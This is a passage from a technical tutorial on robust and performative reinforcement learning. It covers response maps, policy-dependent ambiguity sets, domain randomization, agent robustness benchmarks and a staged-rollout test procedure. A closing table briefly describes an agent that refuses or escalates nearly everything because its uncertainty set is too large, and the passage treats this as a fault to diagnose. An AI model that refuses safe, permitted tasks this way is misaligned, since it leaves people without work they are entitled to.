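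$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where S is the number of states.

The penalty's effect is easy to compute if each request in the two-route example counts as a separate one-step problem. If the current share is x, retraining gives the new share

$$0.5-\frac{0.4}{\lambda}\,(x-0.5)$$

unless this lies outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case the new share is the nearer end of the range. With λ = 0.8, the shares are 0, 0.75, 0.375, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.5. At or below λ = 0.4, retraining from x = 0 still cycles between 0 and 1. The theorem asks for λ above 13.6, so in this case it demands about 34 times more than is necessary.

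For larger problems, the required penalty can be very large. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.01, λ must exceed about 1.9 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 10, so the penalty would far outweigh the return and the policy would mostly spread its visits evenly.

Much smaller penalties can work in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid world where one agent steers towards a goal and others can override its moves. The other agents respond to the first agent's policy, and a parameter β sets how abruptly. With a penalty of λ = 1, retraining failed to converge at β = 200. At β = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough.

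Retraining can converge to a poor policy. With λ = 0.8, the two-route agent settles at a value of 0.5, no better than ignoring the fast route. Mandal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, the gap in return between the policy that retraining finds and the optimal policy goes to zero as ε_r and ε_p do. Mandal and Radanovic extended this analysis to very large state spaces with a linear structure in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024).

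If the environment reacts only weakly to the agent, a stable policy may also be optimal. If the fast route's success rate were 0.9 − 0.2x, sending everything that way would be both stable and optimal, with a value of 0.7. If the rate were 0.9 − 0.3x, sending everything that way would still be stable, with a value of 0.6, but the optimal share would be two-thirds, with a value of 0.63.

### Searching for the optimal policy

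Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that aims for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. It never needs a formula for the response map, because it tries out small changes and measures their results:

1. Choose a random direction in which to change the action probabilities.
2. Deploy one policy that is a small step away in that direction and another that is a small step away in the opposite direction.
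3. Measure each policy's return in the environment that it produces. The difference shows whether moving in that direction helps.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the results to estimate the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement.
5. Move the policy part of the way towards the actions that the gradient favours, keeping a minimum probability for every action.

At a share of 0.4 in the two-route example, the operator could try 0.35 and 0.45, which have values of 0.542 and 0.518. The algorithm would therefore lower the share towards 0.25. Retraining would instead raise it to 1, because the fast route succeeds 58 per cent of the time at the current share.

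Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm gets as close as desired to the optimal policy under four conditions:

- Sensitivity. The environment changes at most in proportion to the change in the policy.
- Smoothness. The strength of the reaction also varies gradually. A supplier that blocks customers above a fixed threshold violates this condition and the previous one.
- Coverage. Every state receives at least a fixed share of the visits under every policy. A state such as "customer database deleted" violates this if careful policies never reach it and no run starts there.
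- Regularizer dominance. The objective includes a bonus for randomizing, and this bonus is large enough compared with the environment's reaction.

The last condition keeps the search from getting stuck at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If this condition fails, the error bound increases with the strength of the reaction. The bonus also shifts the target slightly, because the algorithm maximizes the return plus the bonus. In the two-route example, a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy (a standard measure of randomness) would move the best share from 0.25 to about 0.30 and lower the value by roughly 0.002.

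The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations to get within ε of the optimum, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation requires a deployment, or a simulator that includes the reaction, and the operator must wait for the environment to finish reacting. Even comparing just two shares, 0.35 and 0.45, would take about 3,500 requests at each share before the difference was twice its standard error. In Chen and Huang's simulation, the algorithm achieved a higher return than retraining, with or without the bonus.

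The optimum may also change during the search. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies environments that change partly because of the deployed model and partly for other reasons. If the supplier expanded the fast route so that its success rate became 0.9 − 0.4x, the optimal share would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The paper therefore compares a learner's decisions with the optimal point at each step, and proves guarantees relative to those points for methods that also learn from small trial changes.

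### Stability without limits on the reaction

The sensitivity assumption is hard to verify, but Farina and Perdomo show that it is unnecessary in prediction problems if the operator randomizes. The operator keeps a list of models and draws one at random each time. The operator builds this list with a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that the resulting mixture is approximately stable however the environment reacts, even when no single stable model exists.

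Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this result carries over only partly to agents that make sequences of decisions. The operator draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each run, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability:

- A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would have a higher average return in the environments that the mixture produces.
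- A mixture is locally stable if changing the action probabilities brings no gain when each state counts according to how often the deployed policies visit it. This ignores the fact that a different policy would visit different states.

The two are the same if each run has only one decision, as in the two-route example.

Local stability requires no assumption about the reaction. Mandal's algorithm raises the probability of actions with high values, and raises it faster in states that the current policy visits often. After T deployments, the largest possible local gain is at most

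$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}}$$

where A is the number of actions. With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, reducing this bound to 1, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 10, takes about 69,000 deployments.

Mandal proves that global stability can be impossible, using a counterexample generated by the AI model Fable 5. In a small version, an agent has to pass four checks in a row and chooses format 1 or format 2 at each. Under rule A, format 1 always passes and format 2 fails half the time. Rule B reverses this. The supplier sees the deployed policy and adopts whichever rule makes that policy do worse.

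An agent that flips a fair coin at every check passes all four with probability 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, under either rule. No stationary policy can do better against this supplier, so the coin flip is performatively optimal. It is not stable, however:

1. Always using format 1 passes all four checks with certainty under rule A and with probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 under rule B. Always using format 2 gives the same two numbers in reverse.
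2. The average pass rate of these two policies is therefore about 0.53 under either rule.
3. Any mixture of stationary policies passes with probability at most 0.32, so at least one of the two always looks better by about 0.21.

The apparent improvement disappears once the operator deploys it, because the supplier adopts rule B when the agent always uses format 1, and the pass rate falls to 0.06. Local stability does not reveal the apparent gain, which comes from changing all four choices together. If each rule applies half the time, switching a single check to format 1 leaves its average pass rate at 0.75.

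The result also depends on what the supplier can see. If the agent flips one coin at the start and uses the same format throughout, it passes with probability 0.53 under either rule. This probability holds only if the supplier doesn't learn how the coin landed before choosing the rule.

To get a guarantee of global stability, Mandal assumes a bounded transition range. There must be a reference kernel P̄ such that, for every policy, state and action,

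$$\|P_\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)-\bar P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\le\varepsilon_P$$

This is the containment condition from earlier in the section, with an L1 ball around P̄ as the ambiguity set. It limits the size of the reaction but allows sudden jumps. Under this assumption, a version of the algorithm that ignores how often the policy visits each state brings the largest apparent improvement down to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T}}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

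Only the first term vanishes with more deployments. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the second term is 9 and the maximum return is 10, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. At ε_P = 0.001, the second term is 0.9.

Mandal also proves that some floor is unavoidable when data are limited. In the proof, a hidden action succeeds slightly more often than the others if the agent uses it less than half the time, and otherwise succeeds slightly less often than they do. With 20 actions and ε_P = 0.01, an algorithm that sees only the outcomes of its own runs, and at most about 8,300 of them, can't guarantee an expected gap below about 0.011. The upper bound is 9, so the true floor could lie anywhere between about 0.011 and 9. The counterexample with a chain of checks shows that a floor can remain even with perfect information, but the floor it establishes for a chain of two checks shrinks with the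 square of ε_P.

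## Building sets that depend on the policy

A fixed ambiguity set has to contain the environment's reaction to every policy the planner might choose. A policy-dependent ambiguity set contains only the reactions that are plausible for the policy under consideration. To build one, the planner needs an estimate of how the environment responds, and it can no longer use the standard algorithms for robust MDPs.

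### A ball that moves with the policy

The construction has three steps:

1. Estimate the response map. For each policy π, P̂_π is the best guess at the kernel that deploying π would produce.
2. Put a ball of kernels around each prediction:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi)=\big\{P:\ D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\hat P_\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho(\pi)\ \text{for all } s,a\big\}$$

3. Choose the policy with the best worst case in its own ball:

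$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(\pi)}\;R(\pi,P)$$

A deployed policy then earns at least its robust value if the kernel it produces lies in its own ball. Errors in the map for other policies do no harm after deployment, but they can affect which policy is chosen, because a search over many policies tends to pick one for which the map predicts too favorable an environment. The radius therefore has to be large enough for every candidate, not just a typical one.

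In the two-route example, the fast route succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8x when the agents send a share x of their requests that way, and the slow route succeeds half the time. Suppose the planner has estimated this map and allows an error of 0.1 in the fast route's success probability. The worst-case value of a request is

$$x(0.8-0.8x)+(1-x)\,0.5=0.5+0.3x-0.8x^2$$

The guaranteed value is highest at x = 0.1875, where it is about 0.528. If the map is exact, the agents earn about 0.547. The fixed set containing every reaction gave a guaranteed value of 0.5. The set fitted to slow-route data gave one of 0.8, but the agents actually earned 0.1.

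| Error allowed in the map | Best share | Guaranteed value | Value if the map is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.1 | 0.1875 | 0.528 | 0.547 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.513 | 0.538 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With an error of 0.4 or more, the planner again uses only the slow route. At an error of 0.1, most of the improvement over the wide fixed set comes from moving the centre of the ball. A planner who trusted the map completely would choose a share of 0.25, which would still earn at least 0.525 if the map were off by 0.1. Allowing for the error when choosing the share adds only 0.003 to the guarantee.

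### Why robust dynamic programming stops working

For a fixed policy, 𝒫(π) is an ordinary rectangular set, and the robust Bellman equation evaluates the policy as before. Improving the policy is harder, because a Bellman update picks the best action in one state as if that choice left the sets of distributions unchanged. When the sets depend on the policy, a new action in one state changes the behaviour that the environment reacts to, which shifts the balls in all the states.

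Suppose half the requests are invoices and half are addresses, and the agents send everything by the slow route. The fast route's worst-case success probability is then 0.8, so the update for invoices is to switch them to the fast route. This appears to raise the average value from 0.5 to 0.65. But after the switch x is 0.5, the fast route's worst case is 0.4, and the average guarantee is 0.45. The update for addresses is the same, and if both types switch, the guarantee falls to 0.

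A planner could solve the robust MDP for the current ball, move the ball to the new policy and solve again. This is retraining with a safety margin, and in the example it still cycles between 0 and 1. The only share it would not change is 0.375, which guarantees no more than the slow route does. Each solve holds the ball fixed, so the guaranteed value changes with x at a rate of 0.3 − 0.8x, which is zero at 0.375. When the ball moves with the policy, the rate is 0.3 − 1.6x, which is zero at 0.1875.

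If a policy has only a few adjustable numbers, the planner can evaluate a grid of policies, each with its own ball, and keep the best. For larger problems, gradient methods are the natural candidates. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) proposes such methods for fixed sets that dynamic programming can't handle. When the set depends on the policy, the gradient must also include the policy's effect on the ball, and the search may stop at a local optimum.

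Merging all the balls into one fixed set would restore dynamic programming but return the guarantee to 0.5. Capping the agents' behaviour can avoid this loss. If the software stops the agents from sending more than a share c of their requests by the fast route, a fixed set only has to cover reactions to shares up to c. With c = 0.3, the fast route's worst case is 0.56, so the robust policy uses the whole allowance and guarantees 0.518. With c = 0.1875, it guarantees 0.528, the same as the moving set. The planner can solve an ordinary robust MDP for each of several caps, with the remaining allowance as part of the state, and keep the cap with the best guarantee. The two methods give the same guarantee here because the worst reaction under a cap occurs when the agents use all of it. In other problems the capped set may be looser.

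### Robust performative prediction

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, developed the moving ball for single predictions, such as credit scores. A distribution map 𝒟 gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Around their estimate of this map, they define a collection of alternatives:

$$\mathcal{U}=\big\{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}:\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)\big)\le\rho\ \text{ for all }\theta\big\}$$

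They then choose the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the collection. If the true map belongs to the collection, no model's true expected loss exceeds its calculated worst case.

The collection allows the map's error for one model to be unrelated to its error for another. This doesn't increase the worst-case loss when the operator deploys a single model, because only the error for that model affects the loss. If the errors are related, though, data about one model can narrow the balls around others before deployment.

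Xue and Sun also bound how much worse a chosen model can be than the best possible one. For a planner who trusts the estimated map, the bound depends on the map's largest error over all models. For the robust planner, if the ball around the chosen model contains the truth, the bound is roughly √(ρ × variance), where the variance is that of the loss at the best possible model. They acknowledge that both bounds may be loose, so the comparison doesn't prove that the robust model is better.

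They tested the method in three settings:

- Credit scoring with a wrong estimate of how strongly applicants react. Applicants could change three of the nine features that the model used. The robust models performed more evenly across the possible strengths of reaction, and their advantage in the worst case grew with the range of possible errors. With a very large radius, they did worse than the model that trusted the map.
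- Credit scoring with a map known only in part. The researchers assumed data from a baseline model and from two others that each changed the weight of one feature. This left the reaction to the remaining seven features unknown, and the estimated map treated it as zero. When that was correct, trusting the map worked better. With moderate or large errors, the robust approach had the better worst case.
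- A population with a majority and a minority that no single linear rule classified well. The robust approach narrowed the gap in performance between the groups without using group labels in training, but raised the average loss.

Xue and Sun suggest two ways to choose the radius. The planner can list plausible response maps and enlarge the radius until the ball around the resulting model contains the distribution each map predicts. It can also collect a small sample from the target environment and keep the radius that performs best on it. Listing maps is more practical for an agent whose environment has not yet reacted. No KL radius can add an outcome that the estimated map rules out, such as a supplier blocking the agent.

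These results concern single predictions, so errors in the map can't accumulate over later steps as they can in an MDP. An error of 0.1 in a success probability is an L1 distance of 0.2, and under the general bound for L1 balls it could reduce the value by up to 9 on a scale of 0 to 10 when γ = 0.9. The guarantee carries over to agents, but a radius that is harmless for credit scores may be far too large for a long task.

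### How much a moving set gains

In *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026) measured the difference between moving and fixed ambiguity sets in two business problems. In the first, a shop sets prices and order quantities for several products, and raising the price of one product shifts demand to the others. In the second, a company chooses where to open facilities, and each new facility raises customers' demand by an amount that depends on its distance from them. Both sets limit how far the average and spread of demand can be from nominal values. In the moving set, those nominal values depend on the prices or locations chosen.

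The researchers computed decisions from 100 demand scenarios and tested them on new ones. They defined post-decision disappointment as the cost in the new scenarios minus the cost the model calculated. In the pricing problem, the moving set reduced average disappointment by up to 65 per cent and average cost by up to 11 per cent. In the facility problem, it reduced average cost by up to 7 per cent. The cost advantage in the pricing tests was larger when prices had a stronger effect on average demand, and it hardly depended on how strongly prices affected the spread of demand. This fits the two-route example, where moving the centre of the ball mattered more than the allowance for error.

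Computation took 2 to 25 times as long with the moving set as with the fixed one for medium-sized and large pricing problems, and 2 to 12 times as long for facility problems. These ratios can understate the extra time. With 20 possible sites and 500 scenarios, the researchers' algorithm took about two hours for the moving set and 13 minutes for the fixed one. But the commercial solver Gurobi solved the fixed version directly in about 70 seconds and failed to solve the moving version within four hours.

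Two features of the tests limit what they imply for agents. First, the test scenarios came from the same response formula the researchers had given the model, so the figures measure the value of a correct map, not an estimated one. Second, the fixed set ignored the reaction and used the same tolerances as the moving set. Rahimian and Mehrotra did not test a fixed set built to contain every reaction. Such a set would have made the calculated costs more conservative and could also have reduced the disappointment.

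Both problems also involve one round of decisions followed by one round of demand, whereas an agent makes many decisions in sequence. Even a small MDP has more adjustable numbers than three prices and three order quantities. The gains are a reason to model strong reactions, but the percentages don't apply to agents.

Little published work joins robust MDPs with response maps. Rahimian and Mehrotra's review of decision-dependent optimization mentions one multistage study, Yu and Shen (2022), which extends a facility-location model. In performative reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues let the policy change the kernel but use no ambiguity set. No published method appears to solve a robust MDP with a ball centred on an estimated response map, so a planner who wants one has to build it from existing parts and can't rely on published convergence guarantees.

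### Sets conditioned on the logged policy

A 2018 paper has a title that suggests it fills this gap, but it addresses a different problem. Tirinzoni, Chen and colleagues, in *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build a set from the logs of an old policy π̃, the reference policy. The designer chooses features φ, such as "reached the goal" or "entered a dangerous area", and counts how often they occur in a run. The set contains every kernel under which the old policy would produce about the same average counts as in the logs:

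$$\Xi=\big\{P:\ \|\kappa_\phi(\tilde\pi,P)-\hat\kappa\|\le\beta\big\}$$

Here κ̂ is the vector of average counts in the logs, κ_φ(π̃, P) is the vector the old policy π̃ would produce under P, and β is the tolerance. The planner looks for the new policy π with the best worst case over Ξ. The set Ξ depends on the old policy but stays the same while the planner changes the new one, and the environment doesn't react to either policy.

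Suppose the old policy sent 10 per cent of its requests by the fast route, and successful fast calls made up 8.2 per cent of all requests. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the fast route's success probability must lie between 0.72 and 0.92. If the old policy had used the fast route for only 1 per cent of requests, the same tolerance would allow any probability from 0 to 1. The set is therefore tight only for behaviour that the old policy showed often.

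Because a feature can cover many states, the set ties their transitions together and isn't rectangular. Tirinzoni and colleagues still solve the problem by dynamic programming, by adding a number b to the state:

$$b=\frac{\text{probability of the actions so far under }\pi}{\text{probability under }\pi+\text{probability under }\tilde\pi}$$

If the new policy always uses the fast route and the old one used it 10 per cent of the time, b is about 0.91 after one request and 0.99 after two. When b is close to 1, the old policy would rarely have reached this point, so the adversary can make the outcome worse without changing the logged averages much, whereas the logs constrain it tightly when b is close to 0. An outer loop adjusts the weights on the features until the averages match. Because b is continuous, the algorithm has to approximate it with a limited number of values.

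The approach helps estimate the kernel that an old policy produced, but the planner can't use it to predict that heavier use of the fast route would slow that route down.

### Estimating the response map by staged rollout

A planner can sometimes write down a response map from knowledge of the system, such as a model of how a server slows under load. Otherwise, the operator has to deploy several policies and measure the resulting environments. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a map recorded this way covers only the models deployed, and that recording it can be expensive or even unethical. They know of no work that has recorded such a map.

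The operator can make the task smaller by describing each policy with a few numbers that the environment could react to. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that people respond more often to simple features of a model's behaviour than to its exact parameters, which they usually can't see. For the record-keeping agent, these features might be calls per hour and the share of direct sends. Fitting a straight-line response to ten such numbers still takes at least eleven deployments. With fewer deployments, some combinations of the numbers remain untested, as in Xue and Sun's second experiment.

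An ordinary partial rollout can mislead the operator in the same way as occasional test calls. If 5 per cent of the agents send everything by the fast route and the rest use the slow one, the overall share is only 0.05, and the new policy appears to be worth 0.86 instead of 0.1. The operator should record the overall share at each stage or, if the supplier reacts to each account separately, run the trial with a separate account.

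The length of each stage depends on how fast the environment reacts. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast road traffic, which adjusts to new route recommendations within hours, with loan applicants, who may take years to adapt to a new scoring model. If a supplier reviews its customers once a month, measurements from the first week reflect its reaction to the previous policy. Each stage must also be long enough to collect an adequate sample. If the fast route gets a share of 0.1, measuring its success rate to within 0.02 (two standard errors) takes about 1,500 fast calls, or 15,000 requests in total.

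The reaction may also depend on earlier events. The survey describes "stateful" models, in which the next data distribution depends on both the current distribution and the deployed model. For example, a supplier that has flagged an account as a heavy user may keep it on a slow server after its traffic falls. The operator can test for this by going back to an earlier share and checking whether the earlier success rate returns. If it doesn't, a map from policies to kernels is the wrong model, and the account's status should be part of the state.

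### Widening the radius away from tried policies

The L1 formula that Russel and colleagues use as a baseline widens the ball when observations are few. It covers measurement error at the shares the operator has tried, but not the error in extrapolating to others. A simple rule adds a term for distance:

$$\rho(x)=\rho_0+L\times(\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest share tried})$$

Here ρ₀ is the error in the measured success probability of the fast route, and L is the rate at which the error in the predicted probability may grow.

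Suppose the operator has tried shares of 0 and 0.1, measured both success rates to within 0.02, and correctly estimated the map as 0.9 − 0.8x. If both measurements were wrong by 0.02 in opposite directions, the slope of the line would be wrong by 0.4. The planner adds 0.6 in case the fast route deteriorates more steeply under heavier use, so L = 1. For shares between 0.1 and 1, the guaranteed value is

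$$0.5+0.48x-1.8x^2$$

The best choice is a share of 0.133, with a guarantee of 0.532. If the operator deploys it, confirms the prediction and repeats the calculation, the next share is 0.143. With further repeats, the steps shrink and the share approaches 0.146, with a guarantee of 0.538. The wide ball around untried shares makes them look unattractive, so the operator never collects the data that would narrow the ball.

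To learn more, the operator can accept a lower guarantee for one stage. Any share up to 0.267 guarantees at least the 0.5 that the slow route provides, and a trial at 0.25 guarantees 0.508. If the success rate measured in that trial matches the prediction of 0.7, the ball at 0.25 shrinks to the measurement error and the guarantee rises to 0.545, which is higher than the cautious steps could reach.

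The planner can also estimate the widening from several response models fitted to the same rollout data. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) describes using a similar set of learned models to represent uncertainty from limited data in environments that don't react. For response maps, the radius would grow where the fitted models' predictions differ. But models of the same form can make similar predictions that are all wrong. For example, straight lines fitted to shares below 0.1 will all miss a rule that blocks customers above 0.2.

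Knowing the curve's shape can replace part of the distance term. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe a 2019 method by Hu, Li and Mehrotra that protects a shop against every demand curve in a class, such as all convex curves that fall as the price rises. If the fast route never improves with heavier use, the trials at 0.1 and 0.25 show that its success rate between those levels must lie between 0.82 and 0.70, apart from measurement error. These limits hold even if the rate drops suddenly.

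For shares larger than any tried, this argument gives no lower limit, and the guarantee depends entirely on L. If the supplier blocks customers who send more than 20 per cent of their requests by the fast route, the trial at 0.25 falls below its guarantee, and the operator could not have foreseen this from measurements at 0.1. Smaller steps would limit the loss if the block were temporary, but not if the supplier closed the account.

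## Testing the set before and after deployment

Nobody can compute the robust value of an agent whose states are whole conversations. Its developers can instead run it in many altered environments and measure its average return in each. If 𝒯 is the collection of environments they test, and all of these belong to the ambiguity set 𝒫, then

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\;\le\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{T}}R(\pi,P)$$

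The lowest tested return is an upper limit on the robust value, apart from sampling error, so tests can show that a claimed guarantee is too high but can't confirm that it holds.

Sampling error distorts the lowest measured success rate more than the average. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time in each of 22 altered environments, and the developers run it 100 times in each. The lowest of the 22 measured rates will typically be about 72 per cent by chance. The developers should repeat the lowest-scoring test with fresh runs before relying on its result.

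### What domain randomization guarantees

Domain randomization means training an agent in a simulator whose settings change from run to run. The settings u that the simulator can generate imply an ambiguity set, which contains one kernel P_u for each. But the training maximizes the average return over these kernels:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mu}\big[R(\pi,P_u)\big]$$

Here μ gives the probability of each setting. The objective averages over settings, whereas a robust MDP takes the minimum, so domain randomization gives no worst-case guarantee, even for the settings it generates.

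Suppose a direct send is worth 8.28 under the supplier's old interface and 6.12 under the new one, while a dry run is worth 7.64 and 7.28. If a tenth of the training runs use the new interface, the direct send has the higher average, 8.06 against 7.60, although its worst case is lower. The dry run has the higher average only if more than about 36 per cent of the runs use the new interface. The mix of training environments therefore works as an assumption about how likely each change is, even if the developers chose it for convenience.

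The implied set can link changes, since the simulator can switch all 40 record types to the new interface at once. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* points out that domain randomization also keeps the settings fixed for a whole run, so it is weaker than a rectangular model whose kernel can change at every step.

The paper's tests on a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable show how much the training objective can matter. In training, loads weighed up to 0.25 kg and cables were up to 0.5 m long. In the test, the load weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 m long and the random forces could be twice as strong. The drone crashed in 40 per cent of runs after ordinary training and in 12 per cent after domain randomization. It never crashed after training with the paper's method, which concentrates on environments where the current policy does badly.

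### Whether robustness carries over

Robustness to one kind of change only partly carries over to others, and developers can't reliably predict how much. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tool-calling tasks with 22 kinds of alteration, each based on a reported software fault or a published study.

| What they altered | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
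|---|---|---|
| Observations | Typos in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| Available actions | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 points |
| Information about tools' cost and speed | A misleading description | About 40 points |
| Transitions | The first tool call returns an error | About 30 points |

Zhou and colleagues class the third group as changes to rewards. But the agent only receives misleading text, so these are changes in observations in an MDP that counts text as part of the state. A single test of "changed observations" could therefore show almost no loss or a very large one. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In LoopTool, a family of models trained to use tools, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 43 points on misleading descriptions and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 51.

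The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 altered tasks, which included duplicate tools but no runtime errors. Compared with the same training on unaltered tasks, the loss from misleading descriptions fell from 45 to 33 points. The loss from runtime errors still fell, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, while the loss from duplicate tools stayed at about 14 to 15 points.

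Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain on runtime errors to persistence. The model failed about 240 tasks by giving up after an error, down from 380, while failures through a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. The test favoured persistence because a correct second call earned full credit after any error, including a refused login, which repeating a call seldom fixes in practice.

In a more direct test of transfer, a model trained only on altered observations and actions was tested on misleading descriptions. Its accuracy was 23.0 per cent, compared with 18.8 after ordinary training and 30.3 when a training set of the same size included misleading descriptions. Training only on the other changes therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement gained by including misleading descriptions.

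Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained models with simulated users who were vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and with tools that returned errors or truncated, misleading or padded replies. At most half of the practice runs contained this noise, and the researchers made it harder to handle whenever the success rate with noise came within 5 points of the rate without it. On noisy shopping tasks, the smaller model succeeded 36.4 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent after similar training without noise. On the same tasks without noise, its success rate was also slightly higher after the noisy training, at 47.6 per cent compared with 46.5. The noisy test covered only the two sources of noise used in training, so it gives little evidence about other kinds of change.

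Adding noise to every practice run lowered performance. On noisy delivery tasks, it gave a score of 13.3 per cent, compared with 16.0 for training without noise and 21.5 for the full method. It also lowered the score on delivery tasks without noise from 21.3 to 14.8. A set of environments that is suitable for testing may therefore be too hard to train on from the start.

### Mild and severe versions of one change

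An agent can cope with a mild change and fail at a stronger change of the same kind. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation with 13 tools. They then made two altered versions of the tools. The mild version renamed the tools and their parameters. The stronger version also merged the 13 tools into 5, so that moving to a drawer, for example, became one option of a general tool.

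The researchers also varied the harness, the software that presents tools and observations to the model. The simplest harness gave one-line descriptions of the tools. A middle version also listed the tools valid in the current state, and the richest added full descriptions and the object the agent was carrying. Even with the simplest harness, the trained agent handled renaming. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters after the merger.

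| Harness | Fall in success rate | Malformed tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 47.8 points | 81% |
| Middle | 45.2 points | 75% |
| Rich | 17.3 points | 4% |

Many of the malformed calls used plausible names for tools that didn't exist. Training with another algorithm and the simple harness made the model worse at using unfamiliar tools. It completed 2.7 per cent of tasks with the merged tools, compared with 13.5 per cent for the untrained model. Adding a richer harness only after training recovered little of the benefit, so developers should test the model and its harness together.

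Similar limits appear outside language models. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 robust learning algorithms and tested them on simulated robots and vehicles under 273 altered conditions. Its main comparison was between 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher on average under the mildest changes but only 5.1 points higher under the strongest, and both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

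The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. A method trained against falsified observations scored highest under changed observations, but also when the test distorted the robot's actions. Domain randomization of the physics scored highest under changed physics and under delays. Combined changes lowered scores more than any single change, and the two strongest methods fell below half of their normal scores.

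### A test procedure

The results above suggest a procedure in four steps.

1. Hold out whole kinds of change. If the test uses new examples of a familiar fault, it measures how well the agent handles that fault, not how it would handle one that nobody listed. The developers can take each entry in the inventory of shifts in turn, exclude it from training or prompt tuning, and test on it. Changes with a common cause should stay together. If the agent has practised with the new interface on invoices, for example, then addresses sent through the same interface are not a new kind of change. The final agent can train on everything.

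2. Plot nominal and worst-case return against the radius. The developers prepare a policy for each of several radii and test it both in the unaltered environment and at increasing severities, including some beyond the training range. A larger radius is worth its cost only while the worst-case return still improves. For KL balls, the gap between a policy's nominal and robust values grows at most in proportion to the square root of the radius when the radius is small. Radii such as 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16 therefore show more than equally spaced ones.

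3. Compare the worst kernel with the inventory. For a large agent, this means searching for the combination of changes that does the most damage and reading the logs of those runs. The developers should ask which common cause could produce the combination. If none could, they should tie the changes together. If a cause could produce it but is missing from the inventory, they should add it.

4. Run the policy long enough for the environment to react. The benchmarks described above reset their simulated environments after each run, so they can't show a supplier or a customer adapting over weeks. A staged rollout can, provided each stage outlasts the reaction.

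The second step needs a separate plot for each kind of change, because the size of a change can be a poor guide to its effect. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested a robot controlled from camera images. Blurring changed the images by only 13 per cent but cut the robot's score to a third. Brightness changes altered the images seven times as much but had almost no effect on the score. Under a single radius measured in pixels, brightness changes would count as a larger threat than blurring.

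The plots should also show harm separately from task success. In a test where a robot arm opened a drawer, domain randomization and a method designed for safety both scored 99.6 per cent on the task. But the arm stayed within its joint-strain limits in 84 per cent of runs with the safety method and in none with domain randomization.

For the fourth step, companies that run a shared market can use switchback experiments, in which the whole market alternates between the old policy and the new one. Lyft did this before it released a system that continually learns how to match drivers with passengers. Two policies running side by side would interfere with each other, because each match moves a driver and so changes later matches. Each period must also be long enough for the environment to finish reacting to the current policy, since it would otherwise be reacting to a mixture of the two.

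### Signs of a bad set

Some faults in a set become visible only in use.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses or escalates nearly everything | The set is so large that every other action has a disastrous worst case | Reduce the radius or tie changes together |
| The worst case is physically impossible | The set ignores ties, or its distance allows impossible next states | Rule out those combinations or next states |
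| Observed transitions fall outside the set | The radius is too small, a state is missing, or the environment has changed | Widen or rebuild the set and recompute the policy |
| Performance drops only after wide release | The environment reacts to total use, or the new users differ from the first ones | Return to an earlier stage and measure again |

An agent may refuse tasks often because the set is too large or because the tasks are dangerous. Developers can check which by running the agent in the unaltered environment on tasks known to be safe. An oversized set can also make the agent less cautious. If every action has the same terrible worst case, as with the set of all possible kernels discussed earlier, a robust policy may skip precautions because they don't improve the worst case.

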